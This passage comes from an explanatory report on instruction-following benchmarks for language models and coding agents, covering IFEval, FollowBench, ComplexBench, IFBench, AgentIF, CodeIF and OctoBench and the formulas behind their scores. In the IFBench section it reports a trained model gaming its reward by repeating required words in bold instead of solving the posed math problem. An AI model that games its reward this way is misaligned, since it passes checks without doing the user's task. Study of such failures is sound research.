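# Instruction-following benchmarks for code generation and AI agents

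## What it means to follow an instruction

An instruction-following benchmark measures whether a language model meets the requirements people state, using a fixed set of requests and a method for scoring the replies. Most other tests of language models measure whether the model gets the answer right. A summary can be accurate and still break an instruction, for example by running to five sentences when the user asked for three. This is a small annoyance in conversation, but it matters more in software, where a request can carry dozens of standing rules and a model may work on real files for an hour before anyone looks at the result.

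A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. The prompt usually includes a system prompt, written by the application's developer rather than its user, which sets the model's role and general rules and stays in place from one user message to the next. The model's output can include tool calls, which are structured requests for a surrounding program to do something, such as read a file or run a command. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the prompt. A language model that works in this loop is an agent, and the full record of its messages, tool calls and results in one run is its trajectory.

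The harness is the software that runs the loop, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenHands. It supplies default instructions and tools and can change how well a model does, so an agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. *PLE* (2026), a test of 85 physical-engineering tasks, ran most of its models in seven harnesses each. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3 and 50.6 percent in all seven, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 43.2 percent in Claude Code and 31.1 percent in OpenHands.

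Coding agents also read context files. These files sit in a code repository, typically under the name AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and hold the project maintainers' standing instructions for agents, such as how to name branches or which directories to leave alone. By the time a user types one line, the model may already have several pages of instructions written separately by different people. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents from ByteDance, distinguishes six sources of instructions: the harness's defaults, the system prompt, descriptions of tools, descriptions of "skills" (reusable procedures that the agent can load), project files, and the user's own message.

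### The task and its constraints

Most instructions combine a task, which is what the person wants done, with constraints on how to do it. A constraint is a single requirement, narrow enough for someone to judge whether it was kept or broken. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of style and structure rules for code, gives a simplified example. The task is to write a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number, and the constraint is to use a for loop.

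One solution is a recursive function that finds the n-th number by calling itself for the two previous numbers and adding the results. Another solution uses a loop that starts with two numbers and replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + b) at each step. Both pass the unit tests, which are small programs that run the function on known inputs and check that it returns the right values, but only the loop satisfies the constraint.

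Functional correctness means that the code does what the task asks, as measured by unit tests. Compliance means that the code satisfies the stated constraints, whether or not it completes the task. Code can have either one without the other. The recursive function is correct but breaks the constraint, while a for loop that runs one step too many satisfies the constraint but returns wrong numbers. The usual score for generated code is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the unit tests. Zhong and colleagues point out that pass@k measures only functional correctness.

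People often have reasons for an instruction that their tests don't cover, though asking for a loop is sometimes just fussiness. The plain recursive function recomputes the same values and needs more than 300 million calls to reach the 40th Fibonacci number, while the loop needs about 40 steps. A test suite that stops at the tenth number would not reveal this difference. Some evidence also suggests that programmers choose code on grounds other than test results. Zhong and colleagues note that the ranking of models on Copilot Arena, a platform where programmers pick between snippets from different models, has a weak or even negative correlation with functional scores on popular benchmarks. Broken constraints may not be the whole explanation, but these programmers clearly want more than code that passes tests.

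Benchmarks check constraints in two main ways. A deterministic check is a program that always gives the same output the same pass or fail result. For the Fibonacci function, it could parse the code to find any for loops and any function that calls itself. A judge model is a language model that assesses whether the output meets the constraint, which helps with requirements that no simple program can test, such as a friendly tone.

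### IFEval and its programs

IFEval, the best-known general test of instruction following, uses only deterministic checks. Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They objected that human rating is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a judge model's errors become errors in the score. Some instructions also have no clear standard, so two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply has "a funny tone".

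IFEval tests only "verifiable instructions", which are those a short program can check. It lists 25 types. Some constrain word choice, such as including a keyword or using a letter a given number of times. Others constrain length, language, format or punctuation, such as wrapping the output in JSON, writing entirely in lowercase or using no commas. Most types have values to fill in, so "at most {N} words" gives a different constraint for each value of N.

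The benchmark has 541 prompts. To make them, Zhou and colleagues first appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple request such as "write an essay". Random choice produces some absurd pairs, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They then had a model rephrase the rest, because a test that words each constraint only one way might measure familiarity with that wording. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts by hand.

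One IFEval prompt asks for the builder, location and year of the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. The benchmark treats only the word limit as a constraint. The sample reply gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in eleven words, counting numerals, so it passes. This check gives consistent results, but a reply of similar length that credited Thomas Edison or left out the year would also pass.

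Even a simple check can wrongly fail a reply. Suppose a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the sentence in bold. In raw text, bold type appears as pairs of asterisks around the words, so a program looking for the exact phrase at the end reports a failure, though few people would consider it one. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program also tries the reply with the asterisks removed, without its first line (often a greeting like "Sure, here it is:"), without its last line, and with every combination of these edits. The constraint passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, satisfies it. However, the loose score can also pass replies that break the constraint. For example, a 520-word reply passes a 500-word limit if its first line contains 25 words.

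Scores also depend on what is counted. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses another prompt as an illustration, a request for an email of at least 500 words containing two given keywords. A reply that is long enough but omits a keyword meets the length constraint and breaks the keyword constraint. It gets partial credit in the per-constraint rate, which is the share of individual constraints met, but none in the all-or-nothing rate, which is the share of prompts with every constraint met. Each rate can be checked strictly or loosely, which gives four scores. In 2023, GPT-4 had a strict all-or-nothing rate of 76.9 percent and a strict per-constraint rate of 83.6 percent. The rates for PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, were 43.1 and 55.8 percent.

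Qi and colleagues call IFEval the most widely used instruction-following benchmark. It became the standard test largely because anyone can run it cheaply and get the same verdict on the same reply. Researchers still choose it for these reasons. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which studies models whose training text stops at a chosen date, adopted it to avoid the pitfalls of a judge model.

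### Near the ceiling

Current models score so high on IFEval that the benchmark barely distinguishes them. Alibaba's Qwen team lists scores of 94.8 for GPT-5.2, 93.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 90.9 for Claude 4.5 Opus in the model card (a developer's published fact sheet) for its largest Qwen3.5 model. Later scores on LLM Reference's *IFEval* leaderboard, which gathers them from model cards, include 96.7 for Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B and 92.4 for LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 as of November 2026, although the LG model has about 440 times as many parameters.

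Small differences between scores this high mean very little, partly because many leaderboard entries don't state which of the four scores the developer used. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reports all four for GPT-4.1, and they range from 87.8 to 93.2. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus on Qwen's card.

High scores also don't carry over well to unfamiliar constraints. IFBench, a newer general benchmark, has odder rules, such as requiring all sentences to be the same length or forbidding neighboring words from starting with the same letter. *STAIF* reports that GPT-4.1's strict all-or-nothing rate falls from 87.8 on IFEval to 38.7 on IFBench. Qwen's model card lists scores of 89.8 on IFEval and 59.2 on IFBench for a model with only 4 billion parameters. Some large, recent models also have difficulty. In May 2026,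 Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported 82.9 percent for the leader, Grok 4.20, and between 54.3 and 58.6 percent for the leading Claude models.

Training probably explains part of the gap. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) point out that developers train many models on examples resembling the test. One public training set, from the Tulu 3 project, has the same structure as IFEval. A model can get very good at IFEval's 25 types of constraint without getting much better at following constraints in general. Zhou and Shbita also cite Jianshuo Dong and colleagues, who found that rewording or reordering the prompts can lower IFEval scores by as much as 61.8 percent, which suggests that the scores don't measure a stable ability.

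A mock model that answers every prompt with "AAA" scores 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. The reply meets some constraints by accident because it contains no commas and exceeds no word limit. The individual verdicts are still correct, since "AAA" does meet a limit of 487 words, for example. But a model can score well above zero without attempting the task, so a compliance score needs to be reported with a separate measure of how well the model did the task.

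### From one reply to a long run of work

Instructions for agents are much longer than those in IFEval and contain more constraints. Qi and colleagues built AgentIF from the system prompts of 50 real agent applications, adding user requests to make 707 instructions. By their count, an IFEval instruction averages 36 words and 1.5 constraints, while an AgentIF instruction averages 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The longest AgentIF instruction has 15,630 words. Even FollowBench, a general test that adds constraints to a request one at a time, averages only 3.0 constraints per instruction.

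Constraints are also more spread out in AgentIF's prompts than in IFEval's. IFEval has roughly one for every 24 words, so they make up much of the prompt and are hard to miss. AgentIF has about one for every 145 words, and the model has to pick them out from tool manuals, background and examples. Many of AgentIF's constraints apply only under some condition or govern the use of a tool. GPT-4o scored 87.0 percent on IFEval but followed 58.5 percent of the constraints in AgentIF. Compliance is also harder to check in AgentIF. To test whether an abstract has at least 100 words, the abstract must first be separated from the rest of the output, so Qi and colleagues have a language model extract it before a program counts the words.

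Many constraints on agents apply to how they do the work. The finished code may not show whether an agent obeyed a ban on internet access or ran the tests before saving a change, so checking such constraints requires the trajectory, the record of the agent's actions.

The best-known coding benchmarks make little use of that evidence. SWE-bench gives an agent a code repository and a description of a real problem in it, and counts the task as solved if the agent's modified code passes the required tests. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, also scores the outcome. These benchmarks use realistic work, but as Huang and colleagues observe, most of their headline scores reduce an agent's whole trajectory to whether it completed the task.

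A repository's context file might forbid edits to the database migration files and require a new branch for every fix. Suppose an agent fixes a bug but also edits a migration file and commits directly to the main branch. If the tests pass, an outcome test records a success, as it would for an agent that made the same fix and followed both rules. This is a reasonable way to measure whether agents can repair software. A maintainer who wants to know whether an agent will leave the migration files alone needs a separate check of that rule. The maintainer still needs the test results, because an agent could follow both rules by opening a new branch and leaving the migration files alone, yet fix nothing.

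## How general tests stack constraints

IFEval prompts have at most three constraints, all of which apply at the same time. Three is too few to find out how many a model can handle, and the prompts don't represent requests in which one requirement depends on another. Later tests of general instruction following address these gaps in different ways.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints to plain requests one at a time, up to five, so a "level 3" instruction has three added constraints. The benchmark has 820 instructions, from 164 base requests at five levels each. The model answers each level as a new prompt, without seeing its earlier replies.

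### Five kinds of constraint

FollowBench adds only one kind of constraint to most base requests. Content constraints narrow what the reply covers, so "recommend 5 films" becomes a request for five Chinese films, and then for five Chinese films released before 1990. Style constraints set how the reply is written. For example, the model must explain in the style of Shakespeare how the US states got their names, and then must also add some humor. Format constraints set the shape of the reply, which might have to be a table with two given columns, and then a table in which no explanation exceeds 20 words.

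Situation constraints add background that changes what a good answer is without saying how. For example, someone who wants to be more productive at home mentions having a small child there, and the model has to work out how that should affect its advice. This category also includes math problems and small programming tasks whose descriptions grow more complicated at each level.

For example constraints, the level is the number of layouts the model has to tell apart, rather than the number of requirements a user has stated. The prompt shows five solved examples and then a new question. At level 1, all five examples have the same layout. At level 3, they have three different layouts, one of which might put "ANSWER:" before the answer while another wraps it in JSON. The model has to find the examples worded like the new question and copy their layout.

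A sixth group mixes the kinds, for example by asking for a summary in a certain format that also avoids a certain word.

### One item at five levels

One FollowBench item opens with "Talk about domestic animal" and gives three sample passages, all about dogs. The model must then give three more domestic animals that meet a list of conditions. The first condition rules out dogs, so the samples are misleading. The level-5 version has five conditions, and each lower level removes one more, starting with the last.

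WizardLM-13B, an open model from 2023, answered the level-5 version with a cat, a rabbit and a hamster. The table shows the verdicts from GPT-4, the judge model, and an animal that each new condition excludes.

| Level | Condition added | An animal it excludes | Verdict on the level-5 reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is not a dog | Beagle | Kept |
| 2 | Weighs less than 100 kg | Cow | Kept |
| 3 | Can swim | Hamster, according to the judge | Broken |
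| 4 | Has four legs | Duck | Kept |
| 5 | Is hairy | Turtle | Kept |

The judge marked the one failure because hamsters "are not natural swimmers". This is a harsh reading of "can swim", and it shows that some of these verdicts depend on facts about the world as well as on the reply. GPT-4 also answered the item, naming two breeds of cat and a mink. The judge, which was the same version of GPT-4, passed this reply on all five conditions.

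Jiang and colleagues turn such verdicts into three scores. Let s(i, j) be 1 if the reply to instruction i keeps constraint j, and 0 if it doesn't. For m instructions at level n, the hard satisfaction rate (HSR) and soft satisfaction rate (SSR) are:

HSR = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i, j)

SSR = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

The product in HSR is 1 only if a reply satisfies every constraint, so HSR is the share of replies that satisfy all their constraints. SSR is the average share of constraints each reply satisfies. WizardLM's reply misses one of five constraints, so it contributes 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 to HSR and (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8 to SSR. GPT-4's reply satisfies all five and contributes 1 to both.

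The third score, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), is the number of levels a model passes in a row, starting from level 1, averaged over the base requests. Calculating it requires a reply at every level. If WizardLM had given the same three animals each time, it would have passed levels 1 and 2 and failed the rest, for a CSL of 2.

In practice, the model writes a new reply at each level, so it might name a hamster at level 3 and then choose three animals that swim at level 4. It would pass level 4, but its CSL would still be 2. This is common. After GPT-4 failed a level, it failed all the higher levels of the same item only 42.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.0 percent for ChatGLM3-6B, a much weaker model. Jiang and colleagues treat CSL as an estimate of the upper limit on how many constraints a model can follow, but a model that often passes a harder version after failing an easier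 one has not hit a firm limit.

### What the first scores showed

The original FollowBench scores are now mainly of historical interest. Of the 13 models tested, GPT-4 did best. It scored 84.7 percent at level 1, where the hard and soft rates are equal because there is only one constraint. By level 5, its hard rate had fallen to 61.9 percent and its soft rate to 72.3 percent. Its CSL was 3.3, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5 and 1.7 for Vicuna-7B, a small open model whose hard rate fell from 60.8 to 23.9 percent.

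The number of constraints a model could follow depended on the type of constraint, so the overall scores of about three for GPT-4 and about two for the open models aren't general limits. LLaMA2-Chat-70B, a large open model, had an overall CSL of 2.1, but it scored 4.1 on style constraints, nearly as high as GPT-4's 4.3, and 0.0 on example constraints.

Scores also don't always fall as constraints are added. GPT-4's hard rate in the mixed category rose from 40.0 percent at level 3 to 66.7 percent at level 4. That category has only 17 base requests, so a few replies can produce such a jump, but some constraints do add very little difficulty. For the animal item, an answer that names three breeds of cat already meets the last two conditions.

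Researchers still use FollowBench, but not always with the same judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), a paper on training methods, replaces the original GPT-4 judge with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the prompts are identical.

### Checking the task as well

IFEval doesn't check whether a reply does the task, so a reply to its ice-rink prompt can pass even if it names the wrong builder. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes the task in the score by splitting each instruction into yes-or-no questions that cover all of it. One prompt calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It is split into eight questions. The first is whether the text includes hotel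 reviews at all, and the last is whether the summary captures their main points.

The benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. Its score, the decomposed requirements following ratio, is the share of questions answered "yes". Qin and colleagues had three experts grade replies both this way and on a 1-to-5 scale, and the experts agreed more often on the yes-or-no questions, especially for the harder instructions. The questions can still be fairly coarse. A single question covers the length of all ten hotel reviews, so a reply fails it whether one review has two sentences or all ten do.

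### And, chain, selection and nesting

In FollowBench and InFoBench, the constraints mostly form a flat list. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, argue that this leaves out much of what makes instructions hard. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions, written first in Chinese and then translated into English. It sorts them by how their parts fit together:

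- **And:** every constraint applies at once. An example is to summarize a news story in bullet points and within 100 words.
- **Chain:** the model does several tasks in order. It introduces the *Mona Lisa* by giving the year of its creation, then the background, then its impact.
- **Selection:** a condition decides which instructions apply. The model describes a painting in English if the painting contains an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. For the *Mona Lisa*, the description should be in Chinese.
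- **Nested:** one structure sits inside another. The model decides whether a customer's comment is positive or negative. If it is negative, the model finds the reason, and its next task depends on whether the reason concerns the product.

These structures also occur in real use. Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a chat service with more than a million daily users. The everyday instructions were mostly simple, while the professional ones included selection and nesting.

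Dependent constraints need different scoring. Suppose the Chinese branch of the painting example also required exactly four sentences, and a model wrote four sentences in English. A plain average would give it credit for the length. ComplexBench gives no such credit, because the questions about a branch depend on whether the model chose the right one. Likewise, failing an early task in a chain means failing the questions about the tasks that follow. The final score is the share of all questions that still have a "yes" after these dependencies are applied.

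The results for two OpenAI models show how poorly the number of constraints predicts difficulty. Depth in the table is the number of layers of structure.

| Structure | Depth | Constraints per instruction | Characters per instruction | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 1 | 4.14 | 279 | 88.1 | 84.5 |
| Chain | 1 | 4.94 | 352 | 78.7 | 68.6 |
| Chain | 2 | 6.32 | 487 | 75.9 | 63.0 |
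| Selection | 1 | 2.06 | 753 | 81.5 | 66.1 |
| Selection | 2 | 3.09 | 664 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| Selection | 3 or more | 3.78 | 1,410 | 69.4 | 47.5 |

Both models did worse on simple selection instructions than on "and" instructions, even though the selection instructions have half as many constraints. The gap was 18 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 points for GPT-4.

Structure may not account for the whole difference. The scoring rule lowers results for chain and selection, since one mistake can fail several questions. Selection instructions are also much longer, partly because they describe branches that the model shouldn't take. Wen and colleagues suspect that these unused branches cause much of the problem, because a model can choose the right branch and still be distracted by the others.

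The same pattern appears with a newer model and a different judge. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85.9 percent on "and" instructions, 77.3 percent on simple selection and 63.4 percent on the deepest selection.

A model can also get a selection instruction right by luck. Wen and colleagues found that their annotators had made the first of two branches the correct one about 70 percent of the time, so a model that always took the first branch would have done well. To balance the branches, they wrote extra versions that changed only the condition. For instance, replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse makes English the right language. They then counted how often a model got every version of an instruction completely right, which GPT-4 did for 14.9 percent of nested selection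 instructions. This standard is demanding, but it is close to what users need, because a conditional rule should work whether or not its condition is met.

CFBench addresses another weakness of simple averages, which give a minor formatting rule the same weight as the main point of a request. It has 1,000 Chinese prompts, ten categories of constraint, and checklists that rank requirements by priority, according to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark. CFBench can be a stricter test than the others. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85.6 on InFoBench, 75.0 on FollowBench, 74.5 on ComplexBench and 64.3 on CFBench. The benchmarks use different scoring methods, so a 75 on one is a poor predictor of the score on another.

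### Unfamiliar constraints

Adding constraints or making their structure more complicated doesn't help much if models have practiced the particular constraints in the test. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) kept IFEval's basic setup but changed the types of constraint. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. The requests come from real chatbot conversations held back from a published collection, so models were unlikely to have trained on them.

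IFBench has 58 new types of constraint, each with a short program to check it. They cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, formatting, copying and custom tasks. One requires every Nth word to be in French, another requires two statements for every question, and a third allows only words whose length is a prime number. Pyatkin and colleagues collected some constraints from people who had tried them on chatbots and wrote others to test basic skills. They acknowledge that some of the constraints seem contrived, which is a drawback of using only those that a program can check.

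In 2025, many leading models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned the test rather than the general skill. The drop in scores is weak evidence for this on its own, because the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. A model with no special practice on IFEval would probably score lower on IFBench too.

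Their training experiments are more convincing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many replies and is rewarded when the checking program passes one. They wrote 29 further types of constraint for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with 5 to 25 of IFEval's types. Using all of IFEval's types gave the best scores on IFEval, but the number included had less effect on IFBench scores.

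In a second experiment, models learned narrowly even within a single type of constraint. For a rule such as "at most N sentences", the researchers trained one model on limits between 20 and 40 and tested it on limits between 1 and 20. It consistently did worse than models trained on limits between 1 and 20 or on a wider range.

Training on more types of constraints seems to help. Training on both IFEval's constraint types and IFTrain's raised the score of Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 percent on IFBench. Some of the IFBench gain may come from overlap between IFTrain and IFBench. Both include a rule that puts a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, and both have a palindrome rule, though IFTrain requires one palindrome and IFBench requires ten.

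The training could also lead a model to neglect the task itself. One prompt combined a math problem about a flower shop's profits with several constraints, including a minimum of 972 words and a list of words to use. Instead of solving the problem, a trained model wrote the required words in bold over and over. More generally, a judge model that saw the requests without their constraints rated replies from before the training higher. Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a reward for good answers, but the model trained that way scored only 30 percent on IFBench.

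By May 2026 the top IFBench score had risen sharply, to more than 80 percent for Grok 4.20, while the leading Claude models were still below 60. It is unclear from these scores how much of the gap reflects general ability, because IFBench's constraints and checking programs are public and developers can now train on them, as they did on IFEval's.

### Code, tools and lasting rules

These benchmarks provide little evidence of how a model would follow rules while programming. FollowBench includes some coding tasks based on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, but it scores them by whether the first attempt passes the unit tests, so a working function that breaks a naming rule would still pass. ComplexBench's ten task categories don't include programming.

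These benchmarks also leave out tools. The model produces only text, and the checks apply only to that text, so the benchmarks can't test constraints on an agent's actions.

Each constraint also applies to only one reply. FollowBench uses only single exchanges. In a second version of IFBench, the model answers a request and the user's last message then asks for a rewrite that follows a constraint, but the test checks only the rewrite. *LIFT* classifies the constraints in IFEval and IFBench as "global", meaning they apply to the whole reply. By contrast, a rule in a repository's context file might apply only to Python files, and the agent has to follow it in every edit to those files, including one it makes an hour after reading the rule.

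## Turning many verdicts into one score

A single run of a coding agent can produce more than 30 verdicts, one for each constraint. Researchers combine these verdicts in several ways, and the choice affects how capable a model looks and sometimes which model ranks first.

FollowBench's hard and soft rates assume that all the instructions at a level have the same number of constraints. Agent tasks vary, so their formulas have to allow for that. Let m be the number of tasks and nᵢ the number of constraints in task i. With s(i, j) again standing for the verdict on constraint j of task i, the all-or-nothing rate is:

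All-or-nothing rate = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i, j)

The per-constraint rate comes in two versions. The pooled version puts the constraints from all tasks together and finds the share that the model kept. The task-averaged version finds that share for each task and then takes the mean:

Pooled rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j) / Σᵢ nᵢ

Task-averaged rate = (1/m) Σᵢ [Σⱼ s(i, j) / nᵢ]

Qi and colleagues use the pooled rate for AgentIF. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents follow rules from several sources, uses the task-averaged rate.

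The two versions can differ a lot. Suppose an agent meets both constraints in a short task and 9 of 18 in a long one. The pooled rate is 11/20, or 55 percent, because the long task supplies most of the constraints. The task-averaged rate is 75 percent, the mean of 100 and 50 percent. Published definitions don't always make clear which version applies. The dataset card for *OctoCodingBench*, a public release of 72 OctoBench tasks, gives the formula as passed checks divided by total checks. That could mean dividing within each task and then averaging, or dividing once across all tasks.

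### One abbreviation, opposite meanings

The abbreviation CSR causes more serious confusion. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of constraints on generated code, uses it for "completely satisfaction rate", an all-or-nothing rate. In AgentIF, OctoBench and *CFBench* (2024), it is a per-constraint rate.

| Benchmark | All-or-nothing rate | Per-constraint rate | Version of the per-constraint rate |
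|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIF | CSR | SSR | Task-averaged |
| AgentIF | ISR | CSR | Pooled |
| OctoBench | ISR | CSR | Task-averaged |
| CFBench | ISR | CSR | Task-averaged |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on AgentIF than on CodeIF by both measures. Its all-or-nothing rate was 24.9 percent on AgentIF and 44.4 percent on CodeIF, and its per-constraint rate was 56.6 percent on AgentIF and 72.7 percent on CodeIF. Its CSR is still higher on AgentIF, because CSR means the per-constraint rate there and the all-or-nothing rate on CodeIF.

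*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) uses "strict CSR" for the all-or-nothing rate and "marginal CSR" for the per-constraint rate. Because CSR can refer to either rate, readers have to check the formula in each new paper.

### CodeIF's four scores

CodeIF adds two scores to the usual pair. One accounts for constraints that depend on each other, and the other for the position of failures in the list. In this report's notation, the four are:

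- **Completely satisfaction rate:** CSR = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i, j)
- **Soft satisfaction rate:** SSR = (1/m) Σᵢ [Σⱼ s(i, j) / nᵢ]
- **Rigorous satisfaction rate:** RSR = (1/m) Σᵢ [Σⱼ s(i, j) Πₖ s(i, k) / nᵢ], where k runs over the constraints that constraint j depends on
- **Consistent continuity satisfaction rate:** CCSR = (1/m) Σᵢ [Lᵢ / nᵢ], where Lᵢ is the length of the longest unbroken run of kept constraints in task i's list

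For example, a task with five constraints might get the verdicts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third constraint requires a class named Cache, and the fifth requires Cache to have a method that empties it. The model wrote the method but gave the class another name, and a lenient judge passed the fifth constraint anyway.

CSR is 0 because one constraint failed. SSR is 4/5, or 0.8. Under RSR, the fifth constraint earns no credit because it depends on the one that failed, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.6. For CCSR, the longest unbroken run of satisfied constraints is two, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4.

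RSR follows the same reasoning as ComplexBench's rule for dependent questions, and it is only as reliable as the list of dependencies, which Yan and colleagues made with help from language models. CCSR is harder to justify because it depends on the order of the instructions. If the Cache class had come first, the same code would have had the verdicts 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a CCSR of 0.8, twice its actual score.

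Yan and colleagues intend CCSR to measure how consistently a model follows sequential instructions. But a list of rules about naming, loops and line length has no natural sequence, and the finished code has to satisfy all of them. They describe the original lists as "randomly generated" in the prompt they used to prepare the tasks. A language model then adapted each list to its task, with instructions to delete as little as possible, so much of the arbitrary order probably survived.

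Over 1,200 tasks, lucky and unlucky instruction orders mostly cancel out, so CCSR still ranks models sensibly, but it doesn't measure much about sequence. The 15 models in CodeIF's main results rank the same on CCSR as on SSR, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves from fifth to second. That model also has the most tasks with every instruction followed, and these score 1 in any order. CCSR would make more sense for steps an agent must carry out in order, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it, running the tests and committing the change.

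### What a low all-or-nothing rate implies

All-or-nothing rates fall quickly as constraints are added. Zhong and colleagues explain that each new constraint multiplies the chance of keeping them all by a number below one. If breaking one constraint doesn't change the chance of breaking another, a model that keeps each of n constraints with probability p keeps all of them with probability pⁿ. A model that keeps each constraint 90 percent of the time would then have about a 35 percent chance of keeping all of them when there are ten.

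This calculation fails badly on the larger coding and agent benchmarks. The table shows the results for AgentIF, OctoBench, CodeIF and the benchmark in *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei et al., 2026), which tests engineering rules in real code repositories.

| Benchmark and model | Constraints per task | Per-constraint rate (%) | Perfect tasks if failures were independent (%) | Perfect tasks observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
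| AgentIF, o1-mini | 11.9 | 59.8 | 0.2 | 26.9 |
| OctoBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.7 | 85.6 | 0.6 | 28.1 |
| CodeIF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.9 | 72.7 | 1.6 | 44.4 |
| ANCHOR, Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.6 | 69.0 | 2.8 | 19.0 |

Failures cluster in some tasks. On OctoBench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7 checks per run on average, but 28 percent of runs had no failures, so the rest must have averaged six or seven. If failures were spread at random, almost every run would have at least one.

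Ding and colleagues use the gap between the two rates to measure how fragile models are over long pieces of work. The gap alone can't show this, because independent failures at the same per-constraint rate would produce an even wider one, even if models had no special difficulty combining rules or working for a long time. Zhu and colleagues warn that their all-or-nothing rate depends on the checklist's length and how its items are related, so a lower rate on longer lists doesn't by itself show that a model coordinates rules poorly.

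### Why failures cluster

Some of the clustering comes from using an average number of constraints. If half of a benchmark's tasks have 2 constraints and half have 22, a model that satisfies each constraint independently 60 percent of the time gets 36 percent of the short tasks perfect and almost none of the long ones, or 18 percent overall. The formula, applied to the average of 12 constraints, predicts 0.2 percent. This variation in the number of constraints could explain much of AgentIF's result. It probably matters less for OctoBench, where the median of 34 checks is close to the mean.

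Conditional rules also reduce the number of checks that count in a run. AgentIF and OctoBench don't score constraints whose conditions never arise, such as a rule about commit messages in a run with no commits. But this can't easily explain the whole difference. If failures were independent, only about 8 of the 33 checks could apply in a typical run to give OctoBench's 28.1 percent.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, so failures cluster in the harder ones even if they are independent within each task. Vasileva's results show a similar effect from mixing models. She gave 15 models prompts with up to 12 constraints on a text, all checked by programs. With eight constraints, the models kept 40.7 percent of them on average. If each constraint were kept independently at that rate, 0.08 percent of replies would be perfect, but 5.7 percent were. A likely reason is that the average combines strong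 models, which produce most of the perfect replies, with weak ones that produce almost none.

Vasileva then checked whether passing one constraint was related to passing another, within each model and among prompts with the same number of constraints. She used the φ coefficient, which is 0 when two pass-or-fail results are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. The mean over 601 pairs of constraints was only 0.067. The strongest links were between constraints that rely on the same feature of the text. For instance, a reply with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

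*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested the multiplication rule on up to ten constraints on a text and up to six style rules for Python code, using a separate success rate for each constraint instead of one average. For six style rules, the predicted all-or-nothing rate was off by 31 percentage points on average when the success rates came from tests of each rule alone, but by only 1 point when they came from tests with all six rules present.

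In these tests, adding rules made some individual rules harder to keep, but the failures were close to independent of each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97 percent of the time when it was the only rule, and 2 percent of the time alongside five others. Neither study used agents, so their results suggest but don't prove that the clusters in agent benchmarks come more from differences between tasks than from one broken rule leading to another.

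One decision can break several rules. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and followed the one to output valid JSON, a structured data format. Doing so broke four others, including a rule that everything be in lowercase, so the checklist recorded four failures. Some such combinations are impossible to satisfy, since valid JSON can't contain Markdown headers. A zero on an impossible list is a fault in the test, so the all-or-nothing rate is useful only if the benchmark's designers have made sure the rules are compatible.

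### Trivial and serious rules

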